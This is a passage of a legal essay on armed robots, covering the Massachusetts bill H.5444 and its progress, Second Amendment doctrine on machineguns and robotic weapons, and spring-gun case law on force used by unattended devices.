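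The bill's main offence covers anyone who knowingly makes, modifies, sells, transfers, possesses or operates an armed robotic device, so owning one is enough. The bill has no exception for people who already own one, whereas in 1986 Congress let existing owners keep their machineguns.

A first offender would go to state prison for two and a half to five years, or to a house of correction (a county jail) for 18 months to two and a half years. The judge could not suspend the sentence or set it below 18 months, and the offender could not get probation, parole or time off for good conduct before serving 18 months. Terms would rise for later offences, up to 15 years for a fourth. A hobbyist who straps pepper spray to a toy drone would face the same minimum as a manager who puts rifles on thirty robots. Mandatory sentences deter people who know about them, but this one would also apply to tinkerers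 who had no plan to hurt anyone.

The bill punishes this offence only with imprisonment, and a company cannot be imprisoned. Prosecutors would have to charge individuals who knew about the weapons, such as the security company's managers or the employee in its control room. The employee would be among the easiest to convict, despite having the least say over the business, because switching the robots on counts as "operating" them.

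A second offence, which requires no weapon, covers anyone who knowingly uses a robotic device to threaten a crime, to criminally harass someone, or to physically restrain a person or try to. A first conviction carries up to two and a half years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. This is the only part of the bill that clearly applies to the ten thousand humanoids. If the company's engineers ordered them to hold people down, each engineer who knowingly took part could face prosecution. Ordering the robots to stand across a road would not count as restraint, because people could turn round and leave. The bill makes no exception for consent, so someone who uses a care robot to hold a patient still during an injection might technically break the law too.

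### Exemptions, waivers and private lawsuits

H.5444 would not apply to the US Department of Defense or the Massachusetts National Guard. It would also exempt a "defense industrial company" for robots within the scope of its contract with the Department. An earlier version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.2483*, required such a company to get a waiver from the state attorney general. H.5444 would require a waiver only for robots outside the contract's scope.

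If Foundation, the humanoid maker, had its workshop in Boston, it could legally arm a Phantom there under a Pentagon contract. It would need a waiver for an armed prototype that it built with its own money in the hope of winning a contract. The bill does not define "defense industrial company" or set a test for granting a defence company a waiver. A security firm with one small Pentagon contract might claim to be a defense industrial company and ask for permission to arm its warehouse robots. The attorney general would have to write rules for waivers, and those rules could allow or exclude such requests.

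The attorney general could also grant waivers for developing technology that stops people from arming robots without permission, since testing it may require armed robots. Waivers could also be granted for "educational or entertainment purposes", which might include a film set or a robot-combat show. Ordinary security companies have no exemption. Police have a limited exemption for destroying explosives and, when someone's life is in danger, property.

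Any individual could sue, without waiting for a prosecutor, for damages or an injunction (a court order to stop) "resulting from a violation", and a winner would recover legal fees. This right to sue matters most against companies, because there is no fine. It might also help people before a machine hurts them. A neighbour who sees a company's armed robot patrolling next door could ask a judge to order its removal, although the company would reply that the neighbour has not yet suffered any harm.

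### A punch, a school drone and a borrowed rifle

Suppose an engineer orders one of the leased humanoids to punch a warehouse worker. Section 363 does not apply because the robot does not fly. H.5444 would not treat the robot as armed, because its maker designed the arm to lift boxes, not to injure people. The bill's second offence covers threats, harassment and restraint, so it would prohibit using the robot to grip the worker's wrist but not to throw an isolated punch, even one that broke his nose. The engineer would still be liable for the punch under ordinary assault law, which already covers people who use objects to hurt others.

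The answer changes if the company fits the robot with hardened fists for fighting, because the robot is then equipped with devices designed to injure. Software is again the difficult case. If the company sends out an update that teaches ten thousand robots to box, their arms do not physically change. A prosecutor could argue that the update redesigned the arms as weapons, and that the company "modified" the robots by sending it. The defence would answer that a "device" means a physical object and that nobody had added one. The defence's reading is more natural, so the bill probably does not cover a robot whose only weapon is its strength until somebody uses it to threaten, harass or restrain people.

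The school drones that Campus Guardian Angel flies from Austin would be illegal in Massachusetts. They are robotic devices armed with pepper balls, which contain a chemical irritant, and the company both possesses and operates them. Its best argument would be that it qualifies for the educational waiver because the drones work in schools. That argument is weak because the waiver has to be "solely" for educational purposes, and the drones are meant to stop a gunman. If the company removed the pepper balls and relied on ramming, a court would have to decide whether a drone built to hit people is itself a weapon and, if so, whether it counts as "equipped" with one.

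Massachusetts would jail people for running a service that Florida and Georgia pay for. Supporters of the drones would say that 18 months in jail is an unfair punishment for confronting a school shooter, and the House bill contains no special defence for such a case. Supporters of the ban could answer that an exception for protecting schools would soon extend to warehouses and private homes, because owners of armed robots there would also claim to be protecting something.

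Federal law is less clear about the same drones. If pepper balls are dangerous weapons, the company needs the FAA's permission to fly the drones outdoors. The FAA generally does not regulate flights inside buildings, so section 363 may not apply to a drone that stays in the corridors. The crime the Justice Department proposed probably would not have covered the company either, because it exempted anyone acting under a contract with a state or local government, and a public school district is a local body.

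In the last example, a household robot picks up a rifle. H.5444 covers a robot "equipped or mounted with" a weapon, and it is uncertain whether holding one is enough. If a customer gives the robot a loaded rifle and tells it to guard the door, a court would very likely find that the robot is equipped with a weapon, since the rifle is now its working equipment. If the customer tells it to put a hunting rifle back in the safe, the robot is only moving the rifle, as it would any other household object. A court that treated any grip as equipping would have to jail that customer for at least 18 months, which is a good reason to read "equipped" more narrowly.

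The knowledge requirement would protect most other people in this example. If a customer gives the robot a rifle without telling the humanoid company, the company does not knowingly possess an armed robot. A customer whose robot picks up a gun by mistake is also protected at first, but the defence would weaken if the customer noticed and left the robot armed.

### What the Senate did

H.5444 went to the Senate's budget committee. Mintz said it could be enacted before formal sessions were due to end on 31 July if the Senate either passed it by itself or added it to a larger economic package. The Senate added it to the package. The Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a press release, describes an amendment called "Responsible Robotics", which bans possessing, operating, making or selling armed robots and using robots to harass or restrain people. The release gives a maximum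 of five years in prison but does not mention the 18-month minimum or the right to sue. Senators passed the $575.4 million package just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

The House had already passed a different version of the package, so the two chambers had to negotiate. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Matters Pending Before Committees of Conference* lists the six negotiators, three from each chamber. One of them, Aaron Michlewitz, chairs the House committee that produced the text of H.5444. They did not finish by the end of July, and the Massachusetts Senate's *2025–2026 Session in Review Highlights*, from August, described the package as still "in final deliberations".

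The proposal could still pass after missing the July date because new rules adopted in 2025 allow formal lawmaking to continue for the whole two-year session, which ends in January 2027. The package does not appear to have become law by the beginning of December. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last full week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). If the negotiators fail, or drop the amendment to get agreement on housing and research money, legislators will have to file the bill again.

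Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I* describes a similar robotics amendment that senators added to their economic bill in 2024. It did not become law, and Moore filed a new bill in February 2025. The House's near-unanimous vote in 2026 makes enactment more likely this time, but the proposal still depends on a package that is mostly about other things.

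### California's veto and New York's proposal

Both chambers of California's legislature approved Assembly Bill 2681, a ban on armed robots and drones, without a dissenting vote, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024. According to Mintz's summary, Newsom objected that the bill would have restricted useful police robots and limited when officers could deploy robotic force.

Newsom's objection was about the police, not private owners. Together with the Massachusetts vote, this suggests that a ban on private armed robots has little organised opposition in state legislatures, but that a bill can fail over the scope of its police exception. Much of H.5444 covers that exception, including warrants and quarterly reports for police use. A bill limited to private owners might pass more easily, although civil-liberties groups that support the present bill would lose part of what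 they want. Legislators in New York have proposed a similar measure, according to Mintz, but it has not advanced as far as the Massachusetts bill.

### What the 2022 pledge binds

Robot makers have been among the strongest supporters of these bills. In a 2022 open letter, six companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Mintz lists them as Boston Dynamics, Unitree, ANYbotics, Agility Robotics, Open Robotics and Clearpath Robotics. Boston Dynamics later helped write the Massachusetts bill, and its representatives testified for the Senate version in July 2025.

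The companies have a commercial reason to want a ban, because a company that sells robot dogs to factories does not want customers to picture them with guns. Boston Dynamics argued that "makeshift efforts to weaponize general purpose robots" threaten public trust in the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) describes the makers' campaign as a public-relations battle against hobbyists whose videos of armed robots had drawn millions of views. This self-interest makes the pledge more believable, as long as factories remain more valuable customers than armies.

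The pledge is only a promise by six companies about their own conduct. It does not bind a customer who buys a robot and bolts a rifle to it, or a company that never signed, such as Foundation. Signatories could ban weapons in their sales contracts, which would let them sue a buyer who broke the ban or cut off the buyer's software updates, much as OpenAI cut off the builder of the talking rifle. Such a term would be harder to enforce against someone who bought the robot second-hand.

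Probably no one could enforce the pledge against a company that broke it, either. In the 2018 Act that contains section 363, Congress made it an unfair and deceptive practice for a commercial drone operator to violate its own privacy policy, but it wrote no such rule for a promise not to arm robots. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that advertised the pledge while secretly selling armed machines. A company that openly abandoned the pledge would not be deceiving anyone, so the Commission could not punish it for deception.

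## Whether the right to bear arms covers robots

A ban on machineguns or armed robots is void if it violates the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". No court appears to have decided whether an armed robot is one of those arms. The closest cases involve people charged under the 1986 machinegun ban, whose constitutional challenges have failed in every federal appeals court that has ruled. The judges disagree about why these challenges fail, and only some of their reasons would also defeat a robot owner's challenge.

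### The Supreme Court's test

The modern law begins with *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on keeping handguns at home. As Judge Griffin (2025) explains in *United States v. Bridges*, the Court held that individuals have a right to possess and carry weapons in case of confrontation, whether or not they serve in a militia. The right extends to all "bearable arms", including kinds that did not exist when the states ratified the Second Amendment in 1791. But it covers only weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and governments may prohibit "dangerous and unusual weapons". The Court also remarked that M16 rifles "may be banned". Because the case was about handguns, that remark was dictum, a comment that the decision did not depend on and binds lower courts less firmly.

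A weapon does not lose Second Amendment protection just because it is new. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Supreme Court issued a short unsigned opinion setting aside a state court ruling that had denied protection to stun guns, partly because they would have been unusual in the eighteenth century.

For years after *Heller*, lower courts weighed a gun law's benefits against its burden on the right. *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) ended that practice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Second Amendment at the Supreme Court* explains that under *Bruen*, a court asks whether the Amendment's text covers what the person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its law fits the country's "historical tradition of firearm regulation". *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) made this test somewhat easier for governments to meet. The Court upheld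 a ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders and said that a modern law must resemble older laws in why and how it burdens the right, but does not need a "historical twin".

A court considering a new weapon must therefore decide whether it is a bearable arm, whether law-abiding people commonly use it for lawful purposes, whether it is dangerous and unusual, and whether history supports the restriction. The Supreme Court has not said who must prove common use. Among the regional federal appeals courts, the Tenth Circuit puts that burden on the owner at the start, while the Third and Sixth Circuits consider common use later, when the government has to justify its law. Who bears the burden could decide the case for the owner of a new kind of robot, because hardly anyone uses one yet.

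According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Supreme Court's two Second Amendment decisions of 2026 were *Hemani*, about whether Congress can disarm users of illegal drugs, and *Wolford*, about carrying handguns on private property open to the public. Neither was about robots. Judge Bibas (2026) cited both that September in *United States v. Berger* and still applied *Bruen*'s two steps.

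Two pending cases, *Viramontes v. Cook County* and *Grant v. Higgins*, matter more. Owners of AR-15-type semi-automatic rifles are challenging local and state bans on them, and the Court scheduled argument for 2 December 2026. The decision should show how the justices measure common use. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch* (2026) also lists a petition, *Shepherd v. United States*, that asks whether short-barrelled shotguns are "arms".

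### The argument for protecting robots

Two law-review articles make the case for armed robots. Terzian (2013), in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, argued that robotic weapons were not yet protected arms but could become so. Szymanski (2021), in *Gunba Control*, applied the law of the time to three imaginary machines: a drone that patrols outside a house, a robot dog that guards the grounds or walks beside its owner, and the "Gunba", which looks like a robot vacuum cleaner and works only indoors. Each contains an ordinary handgun. The owner watches a video feed on a phone and must enter a code and press a button to fire. Szymanski, a US Army lawyer, expected courts to uphold bans on the drone and the dog but strike down a ban on the Gunba.

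Their argument depends on reading "bear" broadly. Terzian contends that *Heller* did not require protected weapons to be carried by hand, and that the Constitution gives little basis for such a requirement. An owner could add that an old dictionary quoted in *Heller* defines arms to include anything a man "useth in wrath to cast at or strike another", a definition that fits a robot well enough. Szymanski notes, however, that Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote *Heller*, said in a television interview that "bear" did imply weapons carried by hand.

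Judge Nalbandian, who wrote separately in *Bridges*, agrees with Scalia: "If you cannot carry a thing, you cannot bear it." He would exclude guns mounted on aircraft and probably some tripod-mounted machineguns, which soldiers carry in pieces but cannot move once assembled. A sentry gun bolted to a wall seems much like those machineguns. The Gunba would pass this test, since its owner could pick it up, but a heavy patrol robot would not. The test makes weight matter more than danger, which is odd but follows from the word "bear".

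Next, the owner has to show that the weapon is in common use. Szymanski looks at the handgun inside the robot, which any gun shop sells, and treats the robot as a way of holding it. The government would reply that the gun and the robot together are a new kind of weapon. Szymanski thinks the question could go either way for the drone, but the machinegun cases favour the government. In one of them, Jaquan Bridges had an ordinary Glock pistol with a small "switch" that made it fully automatic. The Sixth Circuit asked whether machineguns, rather than Glocks, are in common use, because the switch had turned the pistol into a machinegun.

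Szymanski and Terzian also argue that robots could be safer than frightened people with guns. Szymanski cites a study of more than 130 shootings by Dallas police, in which officers hit their target only 35 per cent of the time. A robot does not panic, and it could protect someone whose arthritis makes a pistol hard to hold. But the Dallas study did not measure how well robots shoot, and accuracy does not help if the target is the wrong person. Szymanski reports that between 2015 and 2018 at least 47 Americans shot friends, relatives, housemates or emergency workers whom they mistook for intruders. He also accepts that a criminal could use a remote-controlled gun from far away, and that a thief or a child could get hold of one.

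Szymanski's preference for the indoor machine has lost much of its legal basis. In 2021 most federal courts gave closer scrutiny to laws that restricted self-defence at home, so a ban on the Gunba would have faced the strictest review, while bans on the drone and the dog would have faced milder review. A year later *Bruen* ended this practice of varying the level of scrutiny and held that the right also applies outside the home, which helps owners of outdoor robots. *Bruen* also weakens his suggestion that courts might presume a drone ban valid because Congress had already outlawed flying armed drones. Congress passed that law in 2018, and *Bruen* gives most weight to history from the founding period.

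Terzian also argues that the Second Amendment includes a right to employ a bodyguard, "whether human or robot", which would apply even if robots are not arms. Szymanski answers on the government's behalf that human bodyguards hold licences and use their own trained judgement, while a remote-controlled robot dog only does what its operator wants. The point about judgement would be weaker against an autonomous machine, which selects its own targets. But the machine still would not have a licence, and nobody could prosecute it for a bad decision.

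Szymanski deliberately excluded fully autonomous weapons from his argument. Much of his case for the Gunba depends on a person seeing the intruder and choosing to fire, so the case would be much weaker for a machine that fires while its owner sleeps.

### What the machinegun rulings suggest

The appeals courts have reached the same result for different reasons. Bridges had fired at police from a moving car in Memphis. Griffin rejected his challenge, relying partly on a 2009 precedent and partly on a fresh analysis. He had no doubt that a machinegun is an "arm", but he found it both dangerous and unusual. Civilians lawfully own about 176,000 machineguns, out of at least 300 million privately owned guns. Bridges replied that courts had protected nunchaku, a martial-arts weapon, after about 65,000 had been sold, and that *Caetano* involved some 200,000 privately owned stun guns. Griffin accepted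 that numbers alone do not settle the matter, but he thought machineguns differed from those weapons because they can kill dozens of people in seconds and have a long association with crime.

In *United States v. Morgan* (2025), the Tenth Circuit reinstated charges against Tamori Morgan, a machinegun owner, because Morgan had not met the burden of showing that people commonly use machineguns for self-defence. A judge in Kansas had dismissed the charges, in one of very few trial court rulings against the machinegun ban. The appeals court added that even an accurate count of privately owned machineguns would not show how many people use them, or what for.

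In *Berger*, the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of a navy veteran who kept thirteen machineguns at home. Judge Bibas reasoned that governments may ban a weapon that is especially dangerous to others and that people commonly use only for crime. He also relied on a warning in an army manual that automatic fire is much less likely to hit its target, which makes a machinegun a poor choice for defending a home near other people. The Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Alsenat* and the Ninth in *United States v. Kittson* also left the ban in place.

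These decisions would lead to different results for robots. In the Tenth Circuit, the owner of an armed robot would probably lose at once, for lack of evidence that people commonly use such robots for self-defence. In the Third Circuit, the government would have to explain why it can ban a weapon that criminals have also rarely used. A robot that fires one accurate shot also lacks the feature that the army manual criticises. The government would do better to argue that a machine that cannot reliably tell a burglar from a neighbour is also indiscriminate, but it would need evidence of how the machine performs.

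Some judges doubt that history supports banning weapons at all. Nalbandian agreed that Bridges should lose but found no eighteenth-century American law that banned any type of weapon. The old offence behind the phrase "dangerous and unusual" punished people for terrifying the public with such weapons, not for merely owning them. Only one state banned possession or sale of any firearm between the founding and the Civil War, and its supreme court struck the law down. He also saw difficulties for gun owners, since legislatures may have had the power to ban weapons but not used it. If courts shared his doubts, a law against owning an armed robot would be harder to defend than a law against using one in public.

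The Fifth Circuit came closest to reopening the question. Jamaion Wilson had used a pistol with a switch like Bridges's to kill a man who sold him a fake gun. In January 2026, Judge Willett (2026) held in *United States v. Wilson* that a 2016 precedent, *Hollis v. Lynch*, settled the matter. On 30 April the full court voted 10 to 7 against rehearing the case. *Wilson v. United States* (Hawkins and Itoh, 2026), Wilson's petition to the Supreme Court, includes the judges' opinions. Willett called *Hollis* "dubious" but voted against rehearing because of the way Wilson had argued the case. Wilson challenged the ban in all its applications, so he would lose if it was valid for even one weapon, such as an anti-aircraft gun.

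Judge James Ho dissented, writing that history should guide the court, not "hoplophobia", a fear of guns. By his count, nine of the seventeen judges had concerns about the precedent. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Signals Interest in Challenge to Machine-Gun Ban* (2026) also reported that a majority seemed interested in hearing a better case. Ho had earlier pointed out that a weapon can stop being dangerous and unusual over time, as the Supreme Court said of handguns in *Bruen*. The owner of a novel robot would want to make the same argument.

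Willett's figures are less convincing. In January he rejected Wilson's count of 740,000 machineguns as misleading because it included guns held by state and local governments. In April he cited nearly 2.4 million registered machineguns as a reason to doubt that machineguns are unusual, but private individuals can legally acquire only about 235,000 of those, according to federal data.

Willett also questioned whether Congress's power over interstate commerce lets it punish someone for merely possessing a machinegun. A federal law against possessing an armed robot could face the same objection, but a state ban such as the Massachusetts bill would not.

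Wilson's petition, *Wilson v. United States* (2026), reached the Supreme Court in July. Wilson asks whether the Fifth Circuit can keep relying on *Hollis* after *Bruen*. Wilson also asks the justices to hold the case until they decide *Viramontes* and *Grant*, because some lower courts have treated AR-15s and M16s as indistinguishable for Second Amendment purposes. A ruling that protects the AR-15 because millions of people own one would help a homeowner whose sentry gun uses such a rifle, but only if a court considers the rifle separately from the machine that fires it.

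### Weapons banned before they become common

The common-use test is partly circular. If a legislature bans a weapon as soon as someone invents it, few people will ever own it, and the government can then defend the ban by saying the weapon is uncommon. If the legislature waits, the weapon may become too common to ban. The Seventh Circuit made this criticism in 2015, writing that "a law's existence can't be the source of its own constitutional validity," in a passage that Nalbandian quotes.

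Armed robots are at this stage. Szymanski warned that "time may be of the essence" for the Gunba's makers, because the makers would have a much better case if they sold many before a ban. Under the test, a company benefits from selling an untested weapon quickly, and a legislature benefits from banning it before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The Massachusetts bill will be easier to defend if it passes while armed robots are rare than if it passes ten years later.

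A software update could change overnight how common a weapon is. Suppose a company sells 200,000 camera mounts that track animals around the garden and can hold a rifle, then sends out an update that lets them fire it. There would then be as many potential sentry guns as there were privately owned stun guns when the Supreme Court considered *Caetano*. A court that counts only possession might call them common, but the Tenth Circuit would ask how many owners actually used them for self-defence.

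Judges have not agreed on a solution. When Morgan argued that machineguns are rare only because of the ban, the Tenth Circuit declined to guess how ownership "would have evolved, had they remained legal". Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, accepted in a 2011 dissent that a test based on history is hard to apply to new weapons, but thought judges deal with similar problems under other parts of the Constitution. Nalbandian traces the circularity to modern courts, which took a rule about carrying weapons in public and applied it to bans on owning them.

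He also suggests that "dangerous and unusual" may be a single idea, meaning unusually dangerous. A court could then uphold an early ban on a robot that often shoots the wrong people without relying on how few people own one, and strike down a ban on a robot that is merely new. This seems the best available approach for new technology, although no majority has adopted it.

### Companies, large fleets and the militia

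The challengers in *Bridges*, *Morgan*, *Wilson* and *Berger* were all individuals, so those courts did not have to decide whether a company has the right to bear arms. Companies have some constitutional rights, such as free speech, but not others, such as the privilege against self-incrimination. The Tenth Circuit begins by asking whether the challenger belongs to "the people". *Heller* describes a right centred on self-defence, which is a poor fit for a company because it has no body to defend.

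A security company would do better to rely on the rights of its guards or customers. A guard who faces an armed robber has a strong claim to a handgun. But the company uses robots partly so that no guard has to be there, and when a warehouse has no people in it at night, the robot has only property to defend.

Police found more than sixty guns at Berger's house, but Bibas's reasoning depended on the type of weapon, not the number. An owner of thirty rifles could therefore claim the same protection for each one. But a single program, unlike a person, can fire all thirty at once, so a court could treat a fleet under one program's control as a single weapon and ask whether people commonly use anything like it for self-defence. Griffin quotes another court's explanation that unprotected weapons can do damage on a scale "disproportionate to the end of personal protection", which would describe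 a coordinated fleet.

The ten thousand unarmed humanoids probably fall outside the Second Amendment, because nobody designed or bought them as weapons. If a state limited how many robots one company could control, the company could claim the Amendment's protection only by arguing that its household helpers are arms, an argument its customers would dislike.

In *Heller*, the Court rejected the argument that citizens have a right to modern military weapons because the Amendment's opening words, about "a well regulated Militia", require them to be able to form an effective fighting force. That argument might have helped a private owner of military robots. The founders' militia consisted of ordinary men who brought the weapons they already had at home, so the clause supports limiting the right to weapons in common use. The Court accepted that household weapons may no longer match those of a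 modern army but said that this did not change the right. Owning a fleet of robots also does not make a business a militia, and in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886) the Court allowed states to forbid private groups to drill and parade as military companies.

### The sentry gun and the patrol fleet

The homeowner with the sentry gun has the right kind of claim, since he is an individual defending his home. But if a court decides that the gun is a machinegun, he loses under the appeals-court rulings. If it is not, he still has to overcome the objections that a mounted gun is not a bearable arm and that an ordinary rifle becomes a new kind of weapon when software fires it.

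The wording of the law he challenges would matter too. A ban on leaving a gun to fire by itself would regulate how people use guns, since he could still keep the rifle and shoot it by hand. Such rules have much better historical support than bans on a type of weapon. A New Jersey act of 1771 fined people who set a gun to discharge itself. It is only one colony's law, and its main purpose was to protect deer, but it comes from the right period and covers similar conduct. A ban on owning the motorised mount would be harder to justify. A ban that also covered a small indoor robot whose owner approves every shot would be the hardest to justify, because Szymanski's argument is strongest for that machine.

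The security company has a weak claim for its thirty armed robots. It may not hold the right at all, the robots are probably too heavy to bear, and few private owners have anything similar. Its claim for the ten drones is slightly stronger because they carry pepper spray, which, like the stun gun in *Caetano*, is a less lethal means of self-defence. The company would still have to persuade a court to consider the spray separately from the drone.

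Legislators who want to avoid these disputes could require owners to register armed robots instead of banning them. A register would also tell the police which houses had a gun that might fire at them by itself. In *Berger*, Bibas upheld the federal registration rules for silencers, which required owners to submit fingerprints and a photograph and, at the time, pay $200 for each one. He held that such small, objective requirements do not "infringe" the right, so the government need not find a historical precedent for them. One of the three judges declined to join that part of the opinion because the government had not made the argument. Even so, a register that accepted every qualified owner would be much easier to defend than a ban.

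## Force used by a device when nobody is present

Even if the Second Amendment protected a homeowner's right to keep a sentry gun, he would still need a legal justification for every shot that hit someone. The closest precedents for a machine that shoots by itself are cases on spring guns, also called trap guns, which courts have been deciding for about two hundred years. A spring gun is a firearm set to go off when an intruder disturbs it, usually by pulling a wire, with nobody present to decide whether to fire.

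### Three owners who set trap guns

In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the English Court of Common Pleas held a man liable for an injury caused by a spring gun he had set in his garden without warning. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth at least £20, he connected the gun to wires across the paths. It shot Bird, who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl. An English court had held in 1820 that a trespasser who knew about spring guns could not sue over an injury from one, but Bird could recover because he had not known. Justice Burrough pointed out that Holbrook could not even have detained a mere trespasser if he had been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

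*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) retells the case of Edward and Bertha Briney as a precedent for security robots. The Brineys owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that trespassers had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they fixed a shotgun to an iron bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at his wife's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, a petrol-station attendant who collected old bottles and jars, broke in to take some. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and he lost much of his lower leg.

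Katko pleaded guilty to larceny, paid a $50 fine and sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld both awards in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). According to the Casebriefs summary, the court reasoned that human life and limb are worth more than any damage to property. The court would have excused a trap gun only against a trespasser who was committing a violent felony or endangering someone's life.

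Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. After someone tried to force the garage lock in 1970, he mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to the doors. Two days later, while he was out, an unarmed 16-year-old removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled a door open, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the defendant argued on appeal that he could lawfully have shot a burglar in person and so could use a trap gun to do it. Many American courts had accepted a version of this argument, excusing the owner if the actual intrusion would have justified him in shooting had he been present. The Supreme Court of California unanimously refused to apply that exception in criminal cases, because an owner's guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door. It added that Ceballos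 would have lost even with the exception, because nobody else was in the building and so the burglary did not threaten anyone's life.

### What the statutes forbid

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures, deals with devices in section 3.06(5). A person may use a device to protect property only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is not designed to cause death or serious bodily injury, and the user does not know it to create a substantial risk of either.
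2. Using it is reasonable in the circumstances as the user believes them to be.
3. People customarily use such a device for that purpose, or the user takes reasonable care to warn likely intruders.

A sentry gun with a rifle fails the first condition, however good its software is. The ten patrol drones with pepper spray might meet all three if the security company put up signs. The *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* copies the rule almost word for word. Texas leaves out the third condition and, according to Justia's *Section 9.44. Use of Device to Protect Property* (2025), assesses reasonableness at the moment when the owner "installs the device".

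These provisions limit a defence and do not create a crime, so an owner in Texas or Pennsylvania does not break them by arming a device that never hurts anyone. Iowa went further after *Katko*. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap that is meant "to be sprung by a person" and can cause serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. It is unclear whether a person springs a gun by walking in front of its camera. California's ban on trap guns, which appears in its hunting laws, is harder to apply to a gun triggered by a camera without contact, because it covers a gun connected to a string or other contrivance that fires on "contact".

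England banned spring guns in 1827, after landowners used them against hungry trespassers in the years after the Napoleonic Wars. Section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861* re-enacted the ban, which remains in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It covers any "spring gun, man trap, or other engine" calculated to kill or seriously injure. A person who knowingly leaves someone else's device in place is also guilty, so the buyer of a house with an armed sentry gun would have to switch it off.

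English judges have disagreed about how broadly to read "engine". In 1964 a court held that a husband who wired a French window to give his wife an electric shock had not set an engine, because the wires were not a mechanical contrivance. In *R v Cockburn* (2008), the Court of Appeal applied the word to a spiked steel weight that swung down when someone opened a shed door. It rejected an "unduly narrow meaning" and looked pragmatically at the whole object. A rifle on a motorised mount would very probably qualify. The prosecution need only prove that the owner recognised the risk of death or serious injury, not that he wanted to hurt anyone.

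An exception in the 1861 Act lets a person set such a device "in a dwelling house", from sunset to sunrise, to protect the house. An owner who put a sentry gun inside a bedroom window could try to rely on this, though a gun that fires at people on the lawn is protecting the garden rather than the house. The exception covers only the offence of setting the device, so an owner whose gun killed someone could still be charged with murder or manslaughter.

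### Whether a more discriminating machine would be lawful

Courts gave two reasons for condemning trap guns, and better software could address only the first, which is that the gun fires whether a burglar, a child or a firefighter trips the wire. Holbrook's gun, for example, hit a young man who was looking for a bird. The Supreme Court of California called deadly devices "without mercy or discretion" and observed that an owner who was present might realise that he did not need to shoot.

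A sentry gun with a camera might recognise a uniform or estimate a person's age, but even a low error rate matters when nearly everyone who crosses a lawn is harmless. Suppose the software classifies 99 per cent of people correctly, and 500 harmless people and one dangerous intruder come into view in a year. On average, the gun would shoot five of the harmless people, and it would probably shoot the intruder too.

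A device must also do more than recognise a burglar. *§ 20.04 Spring Guns*, from a textbook on criminal law, points out that a device cannot determine whether a warning or non-deadly force would be enough. The warehouse robots in the second test case do give warnings, which makes them better than a spring gun triggered by a wire, but they would also have to detect whether a man who stays put is defiant, deaf or injured.

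The law excuses fewer mistakes when a device uses force than when a person does. A resident who shoots someone he reasonably but wrongly takes for an attacker is usually excused. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, does not extend that excuse to someone who uses a deadly device. He avoids liability only if the intruder was in fact dangerous to the occupants or was there to commit certain serious crimes. A homeowner who uses a sentry gun therefore loses the excuse of reasonable mistake, even if the gun makes fewer mistakes than he would.

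The other reason is that property is not worth a life, and greater accuracy would not change that. Katko was a thief and Stephen was breaking in, so the shots would have been unlawful even if perfect software had identified both correctly. This is the larger obstacle for the security company, because in most states even a human guard in an empty warehouse could not lawfully shoot a fleeing thief to save the goods.

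### The owner asleep upstairs

The argument changes if the device is protecting someone inside the building. The farmhouse in *Katko* and the home in *Ceballos* were both empty, so neither court had to decide whether a device could use force to protect a sleeping resident from an armed intruder. Nobody could accuse that resident of valuing property above life. The English exception for houses at night suggests that Parliament recognized this difference in 1827.

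Self-defence depends on what a person believes. Under *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, force is justifiable when the actor "believes that such force is immediately necessary" to protect himself against unlawful force "on the present occasion". Pennsylvania defines "believes" as "reasonably believes". A sleeping homeowner has no belief about a man at the window because he does not know the man is there. The software has a classification and a confidence score, but the law does not recognise a machine as an actor with beliefs. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, saw a similar problem in police robots, and said in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions* that the rules on police force assume "human decision-making about immediate human threats".

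The homeowner could reply that when he armed the system, he already believed that anyone it later identified as an armed intruder would be a threat to his life. Advocates of spring guns have made this argument by calling the gun the resident's "agent", and have argued that it is especially valuable to old or infirm people who would lose a confrontation. But a human bodyguard can use deadly force for his employer because the bodyguard believes it is necessary when he fires. The homeowner's earlier belief is about intruders in general, while the words "immediately" and "present occasion" refer to one intruder at one moment. Texas does make the assessment at the time of installation, but only for devices that are not deadly.

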